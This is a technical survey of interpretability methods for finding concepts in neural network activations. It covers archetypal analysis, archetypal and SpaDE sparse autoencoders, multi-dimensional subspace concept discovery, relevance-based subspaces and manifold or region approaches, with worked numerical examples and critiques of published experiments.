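Cutler and Breiman (1994) introduced archetypal analysis in a paper of that name. According to *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025), the method grew out of simulations of ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating one day often took a full day of computing, so researchers could simulate only a few days and wanted them to be as representative as possible.

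The method describes *N* data points *h*₁, …, *h_N* using *K* archetypes *a*₁, …, *a_K*:

*h_n* ≈ *s_n*₁*a*₁ + … + *s_nK* *a_K*

*a_k* = *c_k*₁*h*₁ + … + *c_kN* *h_N*

The weights in each sum are non-negative and add up to 1, so each sum is a convex mixture. All the convex mixtures of a set of points form the set's convex hull, which is a triangle for three points that don't lie on one line. Archetypal analysis looks for the weights *s* and *c* that minimise the total squared distance between the data points and their mixtures. It alternates between improving *s* with the archetypes fixed and improving *c* with *s* fixed, and can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

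The four chainsaw crops happen to form a triangle. Crops 1, 2 and 4, with activations (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 6), are its corners, and crop 3 lies exactly in the middle:

⅓ (4, 2, 0) + ⅓ (0, 1, 3) + ⅓ (2, 3, 6) = (2, 2, 3)

With *K* = 3, the corners are the archetypes and the error is zero. With *K* = 2, the mixtures lie on a line segment. If its ends must be actual crops, crops 1 and 4 give the lowest total squared error, 11.95. Replacing crop 4 with the midpoint of crops 2 and 4, (1, 2, 4.5), reduces the error to 8.02. An archetype therefore doesn't have to be one of the data points.

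The midpoint lies on the edge of the triangle. Cutler and Breiman proved that when *K* > 1, archetypes can lie on the boundary of the hull without loss of accuracy, as *Archetypal Athletes* (2011) summarises. When *K* = 1, the best archetype is the average of the data.

NMF needed only two concept vectors for these crops, one for the blade and one for the trunk. Archetypal analysis needs a third archetype because its weights must add up to 1, so they can't all increase when a concept is present more strongly. Suppose a new crop shows the same blade twice as strongly as crop 1, with activation (8, 4, 0). NMF would double the blade coefficient from 2 to 4. With the three archetypes above, the nearest point in the triangle is crop 1, so the new crop would get crop 1's weights. Archetypal weights give a position in a bounded region, while an NMF coefficient or an SAE strength gives a distance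 along a ray.

The position of the origin matters for rays but not for archetypes, because adding the same vector to every data point shifts the archetypes by that vector and leaves the weights unchanged.

Alcacer and colleagues illustrate the method with images of the handwritten digit 9. The three archetypes are a narrow upright 9, a narrow sloping one and a wide upright one, and the other images are mixtures of these. The survey also mentions work that defined artistic styles as archetypes of activations in an image classifier. Outliers can distort the archetypes because outliers are extreme by definition, and how many archetypes to use is unclear.

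### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, adapted the idea to make SAEs more stable. They trained the same SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they paired the atoms to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, the average was only 0.54.

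Fel and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as meaning that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run. The average alone can't establish this, because it would be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees. Either way, a researcher who finds a concept in one run can't count on finding it in the next. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a less worrying cause, which is that different sets of atoms can represent the same manifold equally well.

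An archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a convex mixture of data points. DINOv2 produces over 250 million activations for the training images, too many to give each one a weight. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 averages, *m*₁ to *m*₃₂₀₀₀. Such averages lie inside the hull and miss its extreme points, so a relaxed version adds a small correction *r_i*, whose size a constant *δ* limits:

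*w_i* = *p_i*₁*m*₁ + *p_i*₂*m*₂ + … + *r_i*

The weights *p* are non-negative and add up to 1. The encoder can be that of any SAE, and Fel and colleagues used TopK. These are their results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance of atoms from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
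| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Convex NMF accepts negative activations and builds its atoms from mixtures of data. The relaxed archetypal SAE is as stable as convex NMF and explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE.

This is a large gain, but the convex hull may not be the main reason for it. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations, which presumably makes their average zero. Zero then lies inside the hull, and so does a short enough vector in any direction the data span, so the constraint rules out none of these directions. In their pseudocode, every atom also starts at one of the k-means averages. Runs that share these averages therefore start from the same dictionary, which could explain some of the stability.

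Two further tests measured how well the atoms match concepts known in advance. The first compared them with the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its classes. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class direction and the closest atom was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed version on the network ConvNeXt, and 0.29 and 0.50 on a vision transformer. The gain depends on the settings, since with only 512 atoms and the same *δ*, the relaxed version scored 0.12 on ConvNeXt, below TopK's 0.17.

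For the second test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a feature that detected it. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was 94% accurate, against 81% for TopK. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds because, if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty. The SAEs also had exactly one atom per object, and nobody knows in advance how many atoms a real network would need.

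An archetypal SAE adopts only half of archetypal analysis. Its atoms are mixtures of data, but their strengths can be any non-negative numbers and need not add up to 1. If the atoms were chainsaw crops 1, 2 and 4, the SAE could rebuild crop 3 as half of crop 1 plus all of crop 2, and (8, 4, 0) as twice crop 1. The SAE still uses each atom as a single direction, whereas a mixture of archetypes describes a region. Other researchers have since proposed that concepts are regions of this kind. Alcacer and colleagues add that nothing pushes the atoms outwards and that k-means averages are typical rather than extreme. The atoms are therefore not archetypes in the original sense.

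### What an encoder can isolate

The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. They define a feature's receptive field as the set of activations for which the feature is active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU feature, this is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from all the others.

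A half-space can fail to isolate a concept even when concepts lie along a direction. If three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from zero on the same ray, a half-space can isolate the nearest or the farthest, but it can't isolate the middle one without including one of its neighbours.

In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if its raw value is among the *k* largest. Each feature's receptive field is a union of pyramid-shaped regions, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But fixing *k* implicitly assumes that all concepts have the same dimension.

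Hindupur and colleagues derive these assumptions by treating the last step of the encoder as a projection, which replaces the raw values with the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most *k* non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with one that makes a yes-or-no choice for each feature. The allowed set and the encoder's weights determine which receptive fields are possible. Hindupur and colleagues describe a duality between an SAE's architecture and the geometry of concepts, because one can infer an assumed geometry from an architecture or design an architecture for a given geometry.

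They did the latter with SpaDE, an SAE designed for concepts that differ in dimension and that no flat boundary separates. SpaDE compares an activation with a set of learned prototypes, which are points in activation space. The raw value for each prototype is minus its squared distance from the activation, times a constant. SpaDE then replaces the raw values with the nearest set of non-negative strengths that add up to 1. If the constant is 1 and three prototypes are at squared distances 1, 1.5 and 3, their strengths are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Since the strengths add up to 1, SpaDE mixes its atoms as archetypal analysis does, but it doesn't require the atoms to be mixtures of data.

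Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in four experiments. They scored each feature by F1 in most of these experiments. F1 is 1 if the feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else.

The first used clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Straight lines could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK scored moderately on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

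The second used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The TopK SAEs used the same number of features for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's intrinsic dimension. For example, the cluster of dimension 6 needed *k* = 8. The other SAEs used more features for clusters of higher dimension.

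The third experiment used a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE had a feature with an F1 of 1 for each part of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The fourth used DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs. SpaDE again had the best features and reached an F1 of 1 for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

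The limits of ReLU and JumpReLU follow from the geometry of half-spaces, however well SpaDE performs. But they apply to single features, and several features together may still describe a concept that none of them isolates. A threshold can isolate each day on an evenly spaced circle, so the circle of weekdays that Hindupur and colleagues cite is weak evidence that real concepts are not linearly separable. It is better evidence that concepts differ in dimension.

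SpaDE's results are harder to generalise. The experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, which should suit an SAE that selects the nearest prototypes. But an activation that contains several concepts may be far from all of their prototypes. SpaDE also split one of the clusters in the plane into two. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on exclusive concepts and that SpaDE can over-specialise, and they don't claim it is the best SAE in general.

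In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) apply the same duality to concepts that occupy subspaces. For these concepts, they switch directions on and off in blocks.

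## How are concepts found when each is a multi-dimensional subspace?

Sparse autoencoders represent each feature with a single vector, and CRAFT does the same for each concept. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues proposed in 2023 along with definitions D1 to D4, instead represents each concept with a set of basis vectors, whose number it estimates from the concept's activations. It clusters activations so that each cluster lies near a subspace, and fits a basis to each cluster. It can then split any activation, and the class score the network computes from it, into one part per concept.

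### Sorting activations into subspaces

Methods such as k-means group points that are close together, but this is a poor way to find subspaces. Two points in the same plane can be far apart, and points in different subspaces can be neighbours, especially near zero, where all linear subspaces meet. Sparse subspace clustering, which Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) set out in a paper of that name, relies on a different property. A point in a *d*-dimensional subspace is normally a weighted sum of *d* other points from the same subspace. For each activation *h_i*, the method therefore looks for weights *r_ij* such that

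*h_i* = *r_i*₁*h*₁ + *r_i*₂*h*₂ + … + *r_iN* *h_N*, with *r_ii* = 0,

and chooses the solution with the smallest total |*r_i*₁| + … + |*r_iN*|. The condition *r_ii* = 0 stops an activation from representing itself. Minimising the total favours sums with few terms, as the L1 penalty does in a sparse autoencoder.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. Concept A is the plane of the first two axes, and concept B is the line through (1, 0, 1, 0). The data contain three activations from A and two from B:

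- *a*₁ = (2, 0, 0, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 2, 0, 0), *a*₃ = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- *b*₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0), *b*₂ = (3, 0, 3, 0)

The cheapest sums are *a*₃ = ½*a*₁ + ½*a*₂, *a*₁ = 2*a*₃ − *a*₂, *a*₂ = 2*a*₃ − *a*₁, *b*₁ = ⅓*b*₂ and *b*₂ = 3*b*₁. None of them mixes A with B. The similarity of two activations is then |*r_ij*| + |*r_ji*|:

| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | – | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
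| *a*₂ | 2 | – | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₃ | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| *b*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 3.33 |
| *b*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | – |

Spectral clustering treats these similarities as the strengths of links between points and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It computes a matrix called the graph Laplacian from the similarities, takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, whose entries differ little between strongly linked points, and runs k-means on those entries. No links connect A and B here, so the groups are easy to find. If k-means is instead run directly on the activations with two clusters, the error is lowest when *b*₂ is on its own and the other four points are together.

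Real activations are noisy, so requiring exact sums is impractical. Vielhaben and colleagues used a faster variant, elastic net subspace clustering, which tolerates some error, and they discarded activations that needed unusually large weights. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), a forerunner of MCD, already used this procedure. It still takes a lot of computation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), an outside evaluation, limited MCD to a random sample of 10,000 activations per class.

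Another problem is that MCD's clustering step assumes each activation lies in one subspace, but the method later represents activations as sums of several concepts. The activation at an image position that shows both fur and grass may lie in neither concept's subspace, so the algorithm must either assign it to one cluster anyway or discard it.

### Splitting the activation and the class score

MCD next runs PCA on each cluster and keeps the leading components as the concept's basis. It decides how many to keep using a 1971 heuristic by Fukunaga and Olsen, which drops components whose variance is small compared with the largest. Users therefore don't have to choose a concept's dimension in advance.

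The concepts usually don't fill activation space. MCD therefore adds a remainder concept, the orthogonal complement, which contains every vector perpendicular to all the concepts. If the concepts' bases and the remainder's basis together form a basis of the whole space, every activation splits in exactly one way:

*h* = *h*_A + *h*_B + … + *h*_⊥

In the four-neuron example, A and B together span the first three axes, so the remainder is the fourth axis. For the activation (3, 2, 1, 2), B's part must be (1, 0, 1, 0), because only B extends along the third axis. That leaves (2, 2, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0, 2) for the remainder. The length of a concept's part measures how strongly the concept is present. Computing this length at every position of an image gives a concept activation map.

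How much a concept matters for a class depends on the layers that follow. In many image classifiers, the last hidden layer is followed only by averaging over positions and a linear layer. The class score before any normalisation, called the logit, is then *h* · *w* plus a constant, where *w* is the class's weight vector. Because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products,

*h* · *w* = *h*_A · *w* + *h*_B · *w* + … + *h*_⊥ · *w*

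Each term is one concept's contribution. Vielhaben and colleagues call this the completeness relation. With *w* = (1, 0.5, 2, 1) and no constant, the example comes out like this:

| | Part of the activation | Contribution to the logit | Part of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | (−1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
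| Total | (3, 2, 1, 2) | 8 | (1, 0.5, 2, 1) |

The same calculation at each position gives a heatmap for each concept, and the average of the heatmap is that concept's contribution. For a photograph of a police van, MCD found five concepts that looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tires. All five contributed positively, while the remainder, mostly background, contributed negatively.

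The last column of the table leads to a score for the whole set of concepts. The remainder's part of the weights, *w*_⊥, is perpendicular to everything the concepts span, so by Pythagoras the squared length of *w* is |*w*_⊥|² plus the squared length of the rest. The completeness score is the share that the concepts cover:

*η* = 1 − |*w*_⊥|² / |*w*|²

In the example, the score *η* is 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84, but the concepts supply only 6 of the logit's 8 points. Calculating *η* takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but it ignores the data, so a large weight counts in full even on a direction along which activations hardly vary. An earlier measure by Yeh and colleagues tested how accurately a classifier could still predict the labels from the concepts.

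### How much the completeness relation guarantees

The contributions add up to the logit for any subspaces that together form a basis, including random ones, so this relation cannot show that the method found the right subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that it guarantees that the concepts reflect the network's actual reasoning.

Each concept's contribution also depends on which other concepts are in the set. If MCD had missed B, A's part of the activation would be (3, 2, 0, 0) and its contribution would be 4 instead of 3. An activation of (0, 0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to A, but it splits into (−1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (1, 0, 1, 0) for B. A appears to be present because its part cancels the first coordinate of B's part.

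This cancelling also affects MCD's global relevance scores. A concept's score for a class is the length of the concept's part of *w* divided by the length of *w*. If all the concepts are perpendicular, the squares of these scores add up to *η*. In the example, B's score is 2.83/2.5 = 1.13. B's part is longer than the whole weight vector because A's part points partly in the opposite direction.

Vielhaben and colleagues try to limit this effect using the principal angles between subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, up to the dimension of the smaller subspace. Two planes that share a line have a first principal angle of zero. A and B have only one principal angle, 45 degrees, because B is a line. The paper states that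 the angle between two concepts' parts of *w* lies between the smallest and largest principal angles. Only the lower limit is valid, because two parts can point in nearly opposite directions even when their subspaces are close. In the example, the two limits would make the angle exactly 45 degrees, but it is 129 degrees.

### Why the subspaces must be independent

MCD assumes that the concepts are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the zero point. According to the paper, this held in all its experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that an activation can be split among the concepts in only one way. For example, three lines in a plane, through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), meet only at zero. The activation (2, 1) is twice the first vector plus the second, but it is also the first plus the third. With class weights (1, 1), the three concepts contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the logit in one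 case and 1, 0 and 2 in the other. Both add up to the logit of 3, so both satisfy the completeness relation. The paper suggests removing any intersection and treating it as a separate concept, but that doesn't help here because the lines already meet only at zero.

The decomposition needs independent subspaces. Elhamifar and Vidal call subspaces independent if the dimension of their joint span equals the sum of their separate dimensions. Three lines in a plane are not independent because their dimensions add up to three but they span only two. *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* (2021) points out that perpendicular subspaces are always independent. Subspaces can also be independent without being perpendicular, as A and B are.

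Sparse subspace clustering can work even when the subspaces are not independent. For independent subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal proved that each point's sum uses only points from its own subspace, provided the data are noise-free and each subspace has enough points. They proved the same for subspaces that are only disjoint, if the smallest principal angles between them are large enough given how the points are spread. Lines always meet that condition if the points are scaled to length one, so the method can separate the three lines. MCD's clustering step can therefore find concepts that its decomposition step cannot handle.

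Independence also rules out superposition, because it limits the concepts' total dimension to the number of neurons. In the experiments with ResNet50v2, concepts for one class took up roughly 212 of 2,048 dimensions. The concepts of all ten classes would together need about 2,120, so they could not all be independent. Analysing one class at a time keeps MCD within the limit, but the subspaces it finds may still overlap with other classes' concepts. A sparse autoencoder allows overlapping atoms and uses sparsity to select among the possible splits, and learned dictionaries of subspaces can do the same with blocks.

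### Experiments on ten classes

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes. They used two versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network, trained by different procedures (the newer is ResNet50v2), and Swin, a vision transformer. They compared standard MCD with three variants. The first replaces subspace clustering with k-means, the second makes the subspaces perpendicular after finding them, and the third uses PCA and treats each component as a one-dimensional concept.

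One measure for ResNet50v2 was the number of concepts each variant needed to reach a completeness of 0.5. Another was how different a class's concepts were, calculated as the root mean square of the principal angles between their subspaces, in radians. This is 0 for identical subspaces and 1.57 for perpendicular ones.

| Variant | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Difference between concepts |
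|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
| MCD made perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

PCA needs about 30 times as many concepts as MCD, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's explanations are more concise. MCD does give a person fewer concepts to look at, but it is not a more compact description of the weights, because its 4.8 concepts of 44 dimensions make about 212 dimensions, while PCA needs 147. A concept with 44 dimensions also doesn't necessarily vary in 44 meaningful ways, because PCA within each cluster keeps whatever varies enough, including noise and mixtures of concepts.

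The other main test, concept flipping, assigns each image position to the concept most active there, then removes concepts in order of their contribution and fills the gaps from the surroundings. If the concepts and their contributions are right, accuracy should fall quickly as more of the image disappears. Accuracy fell faster for MCD than for the k-means variant or ACE. ACE has no contributions for single images, so the test removed its concepts in order of their global TCAV scores, which may have put ACE at a disadvantage.

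With the PCA and perpendicular variants, by contrast, removing the first concept lowered accuracy and removing more hardly changed it, because the first concept covered almost the whole object. A method that returns "dog" as its only concept for a dog would produce the steepest curve, so Vielhaben and colleagues looked for a steep fall that took several concepts. That criterion is reasonable, but it means the curve alone can't rank the methods.

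The four-neuron example suggests why perpendicular concepts did badly. The variant first picks the subspace that raises completeness most, here B, and keeps it unchanged. It then turns A to be perpendicular to B, which gives the plane spanned by (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The activation now splits into (2, 0, 2, 0) for B and (1, 2, −1, 0) for A, so B's contribution rises from 3 to 6 and A's falls from 3 to 0. The total, including the remainder, is still 8, and *η* is still 0.84, but everything the two concepts had in common is now assigned to B. On a photograph of a golden retriever, standard MCD separated the head from the fur, but the perpendicular variants did not.

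Comparing the networks is harder. For beach wagons, five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 on ResNet50, 0.84 on Swin and 0.49 on ResNet50v2. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered a smaller share of ResNet50v2's weights than three concepts covered of ResNet50's. The paper interprets this as a sign that the newer training produces a richer structure. The results do show that the class weights are spread over more directions, although Swin has only 768 dimensions, so a subspace of a given size covers more of its space to begin with. The visual comparison adds little, because the paper first describes ResNet50's concepts as narrower than ResNet50v2's but calls them broader in its summary.

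### Whether people can recognise the concepts

None of these tests involved asking people what the concepts meant. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did, using the same ten classes. It also proposes HU-MCD, a new version of MCD with different inputs to the clustering. A segmentation model cuts each image into objects and parts, and the classifier processes each segment with the rest of the image masked out. HU-MCD then uses the same subspace clustering, PCA bases and completeness relation as MCD.

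Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. The results exclude anyone who scored below the chance level of 20%, which left 41 people.

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

MCD did poorly on the matching task even though people thought they recognised half of its concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that many of a class's concepts looked alike, so people could name them but not tell them apart. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to explain. But it is little evidence against subspaces, since HU-MCD also uses them and scored highest. MCD probably did worse because its regions follow the coarse grid of the last layer and cut across objects, while HU-MCD's follow the objects' outlines.

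### Earlier layers and relevant subspaces

An activation can be split into concepts at any layer, but the concepts' contributions add up to the output only if the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) separates this condition from the other one behind MCD's relation, exact reconstruction of the activation from its parts. Exact reconstruction alone ensures that the parts together contain all the information the network needs for its output, whatever layers follow, but it doesn't give each concept a well-defined share.

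Suppose the network subtracts 5 from the 8 in the example and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 3. Adding each part on its own to an activation of zero gives each a contribution of 0. Removing each part from the full activation lowers the output by 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. With a linear output, both procedures would give the same numbers and the right total. Kůr and colleagues derived a limit on the discrepancy for smooth non-linear functions, but in their experiments with a non-linear decoder, this limit was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error.

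Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, offer a way to work at earlier layers. They start from an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each neuron *j* a relevance *R_j* for one image. Dividing by the neuron's activation gives a context vector *c* with entries *c_j* = *R_j*/*h_j*, or zero for inactive neurons. It describes how the network responds to each neuron in that image. If the columns of a matrix *U_k* are a perpendicular basis of subspace *k*, with vectors of length one, the relevance of the subspace is

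*R_k* = (*U_k*ᵀ*h*) · (*U_k*ᵀ*c*)

When only a linear layer follows and every neuron is active, *c* equals *w*, and *R_k* is the contribution MCD would compute for perpendicular subspaces. At earlier layers, *c* changes from image to image. The relevances still add up to the neurons' total if the subspaces are perpendicular and together span the space, but any errors in the attribution method affect them too.

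Chormai and colleagues choose subspaces by importance, whereas MCD chooses them by how activations cluster and measures their importance afterwards. Their simpler method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of *hc*ᵀ + *ch*ᵀ. Replacing *c* with *h* gives PCA without subtracting the mean.

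For example, two neurons might have activations (3, 1) for one image and (−3, 1) for another, with a context vector of (0, 1) for both. PCA without centring returns the first axis, where the activations are largest, although the network does not use it, while PRCA returns the second axis.

The other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the space into several perpendicular subspaces. It averages each subspace's positive relevance over images, giving more weight to high values so that each subspace specialises in certain images. It then combines the results across subspaces with a square-root average, which favours balance. Relevances of 4 and 4 score 4, while 8 and 0 score only 2. Training starts from random subspaces and alternates between improving this score and making the subspaces perpendicular again. For basketball images, four subspaces picked out the court,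 the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

This result complicates the case against perpendicular concepts. The order in which MCD makes its subspaces perpendicular probably caused much of the problem with its perpendicular variant, because the first subspace gets everything the concepts share. DRSA's balancing step discourages this. The difference in layers may also matter, since DRSA worked on an intermediate layer.

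Chormai and colleagues evaluated both methods by removing image patches in order of relevance, with lower scores for a faster fall in the class score. These are the results for a VGG16 classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation:

| One direction per class | Score | Four subspaces per class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | Random | 4.07 |
| PCA | 7.92 | Neurons grouped by Network Dissection's labels | 3.36 |
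| Most relevant neuron | 7.67 | DRSA without the context vector | 3.20 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | DRSA | 2.81 |

An explanation using the whole space scored 5.97, so PRCA's single direction did better than all the directions combined. A proposed explanation is that PRCA leaves out signals that count against the class. PRCA has a large lead over the other single directions. DRSA's advantage is smaller. Even four random subspaces improved the score from 5.97 to 4.07, so more than half of the gain came from splitting the explanation at all. On NFNet, a newer classifier, DRSA scored 1.96 both with and without the context vector.

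These scores don't show how many dimensions a concept has, because the researchers gave each of the four subspaces a quarter of the neurons' dimensions. MCD instead estimates the number from the data.

Chormai and colleagues tested the method on a known flaw in the same VGG16 network, which recognises cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters. One of the four subspaces for "carton" responded to the watermark, and its relevance separated images affected by the flaw from unaffected ones with an AUROC of 0.909 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Clustering ordinary heatmaps reached 0.842. They then added watermarks to a quarter of the images of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8, but it required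 images with artificial watermarks.

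## How are concepts found when each is a curved manifold or a region?

A subspace that contains a concept usually also contains many points that the network never uses, such as the centre of the weekday circle, and a manifold can exclude them. Researchers define concept manifolds and regions in at least three ways. Some assign each activation to one manifold, which makes concept discovery a clustering problem. Others treat an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, one for each concept present. A more recent proposal keeps the sum but replaces the manifolds with convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

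### Clustering activations into manifolds

The 2024 paper by Vielhaben and colleagues introduced non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery (NLMCD). It describes an activation by how close it lies to each concept's manifold. NLMCD doesn't fit equations to the manifolds but looks for clusters, in three steps:

1. UMAP, a method best known for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, reduces the activations to 50 dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.
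2. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense groups of points with sparser space between them.
3. Each activation gets a soft membership score for every cluster, which is higher the closer it lies to that cluster.

UMAP starts by linking each activation to its *k* nearest neighbours. The link from activation *i* to activation *j*, at distance *d_ij*, has the weight

exp(−(*d_ij* − *ρ_i*) / *σ_i*)

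Here *ρ_i* is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and *σ_i* makes the weights add up to log₂ *k*. UMAP then arranges the points in the smaller space so that the links have similar weights there. UMAP links only neighbours, so it can follow a curved surface step by step instead of measuring straight across it.

HDBSCAN roughly works by linking all points closer together than some threshold, then lowering the threshold so that large groups split into smaller ones. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of thresholds and labels the points outside them as noise. Unlike k-means, it needs no preset number of clusters and doesn't favour round ones. For example, it can separate two interlocking crescents, whereas k-means cuts across both.

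UMAP evens out differences in density that HDBSCAN needs to find clusters. Suppose an activation's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3. UMAP gives the links weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. It would give the same weights at distances of 10, 20 and 30, because *ρ_i* and *σ_i* would also be ten times as large. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density. They also acknowledge undersampling, which can make a continuous surface look like several separate patches because there are too few points on it. Finally, they acknowledge rather high noise rates, which means that HDBSCAN left many activations outside every cluster.

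### A test with neighbouring layers

Vielhaben and colleagues wanted concepts so that they could compare the layers of different networks. Their measure generalises the Rand index to soft scores. The Rand index is the share of input pairs that two clusterings either both put in the same cluster or both separate.

A sanity check on four vision transformers matched each layer to the layer most similar to it. The best match should be an adjacent layer, so the score is the share of layers for which it is. NLMCD scored higher than the linear baselines, but k-means came close to it. MCD's subspaces did worst on class tokens, which represent the whole image, with scores from 0.16 to 0.33. Picking matches at random in a twelve-layer network would score 2/12, or 0.17, on average, so the lowest subspace score is at chance level.

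Passing this test is weak evidence that concepts are curved. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives, so adjacent layers have similar activations, and any method that treats similar data similarly should match them. k-means came close, even though it makes the kind of simplification that proponents of manifolds reject. With twelve layers, a difference of one layer changes the score by 0.08.

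The poor result for subspaces is more informative because it suggests that MCD finds quite different concepts in layers with similar activations. That may be a problem with the method rather than with subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues designed MCD for the last hidden layer, and the Rand index compares clusterings, so it may favour methods that produce clusters. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Vielhaben and colleagues only hypothesise that manifolds capture the geometry better. They mainly found that networks trained with more supervision tended to organise their activations less by meaning.

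NLMCD also lacks MCD's completeness relation, under which the concepts' contributions add up to the class score. A membership score of 0.7 measures how close an activation is to a concept, but not which vector the concept adds to the activation, so a researcher can't rebuild the activation from its scores or subtract one concept's part from it.

### Regions around labelled examples

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) also replaced directions with clusters, but for concepts that a user defines by example. The method generalises TCAV, which needs a flat boundary between activations with and without the concept. Their example is a classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer needs flat boundaries between the classes, but the network need not put both striped animals on the same side of a flat boundary. If tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions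 at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate each animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar assume only that examples with and without the concept lie in different clusters. They measure closeness with a kernel *κ*, a function that is larger the closer two activations are. The concept density at a point *h* is

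*ρ*(*h*) = average *κ*(*h*, examples with the concept) − average *κ*(*h*, examples without it)

If *κ* is the exponential of minus the squared distance, the density is 0.48 at the tigers and zebras, −0.48 at the lions and cows, and 0 in the middle. Computing the density is slow with many examples, so the method trains a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which needs only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of activation space that the classifier assigns to the concept. The method scores a class by the share of its images whose activations fall in this region.

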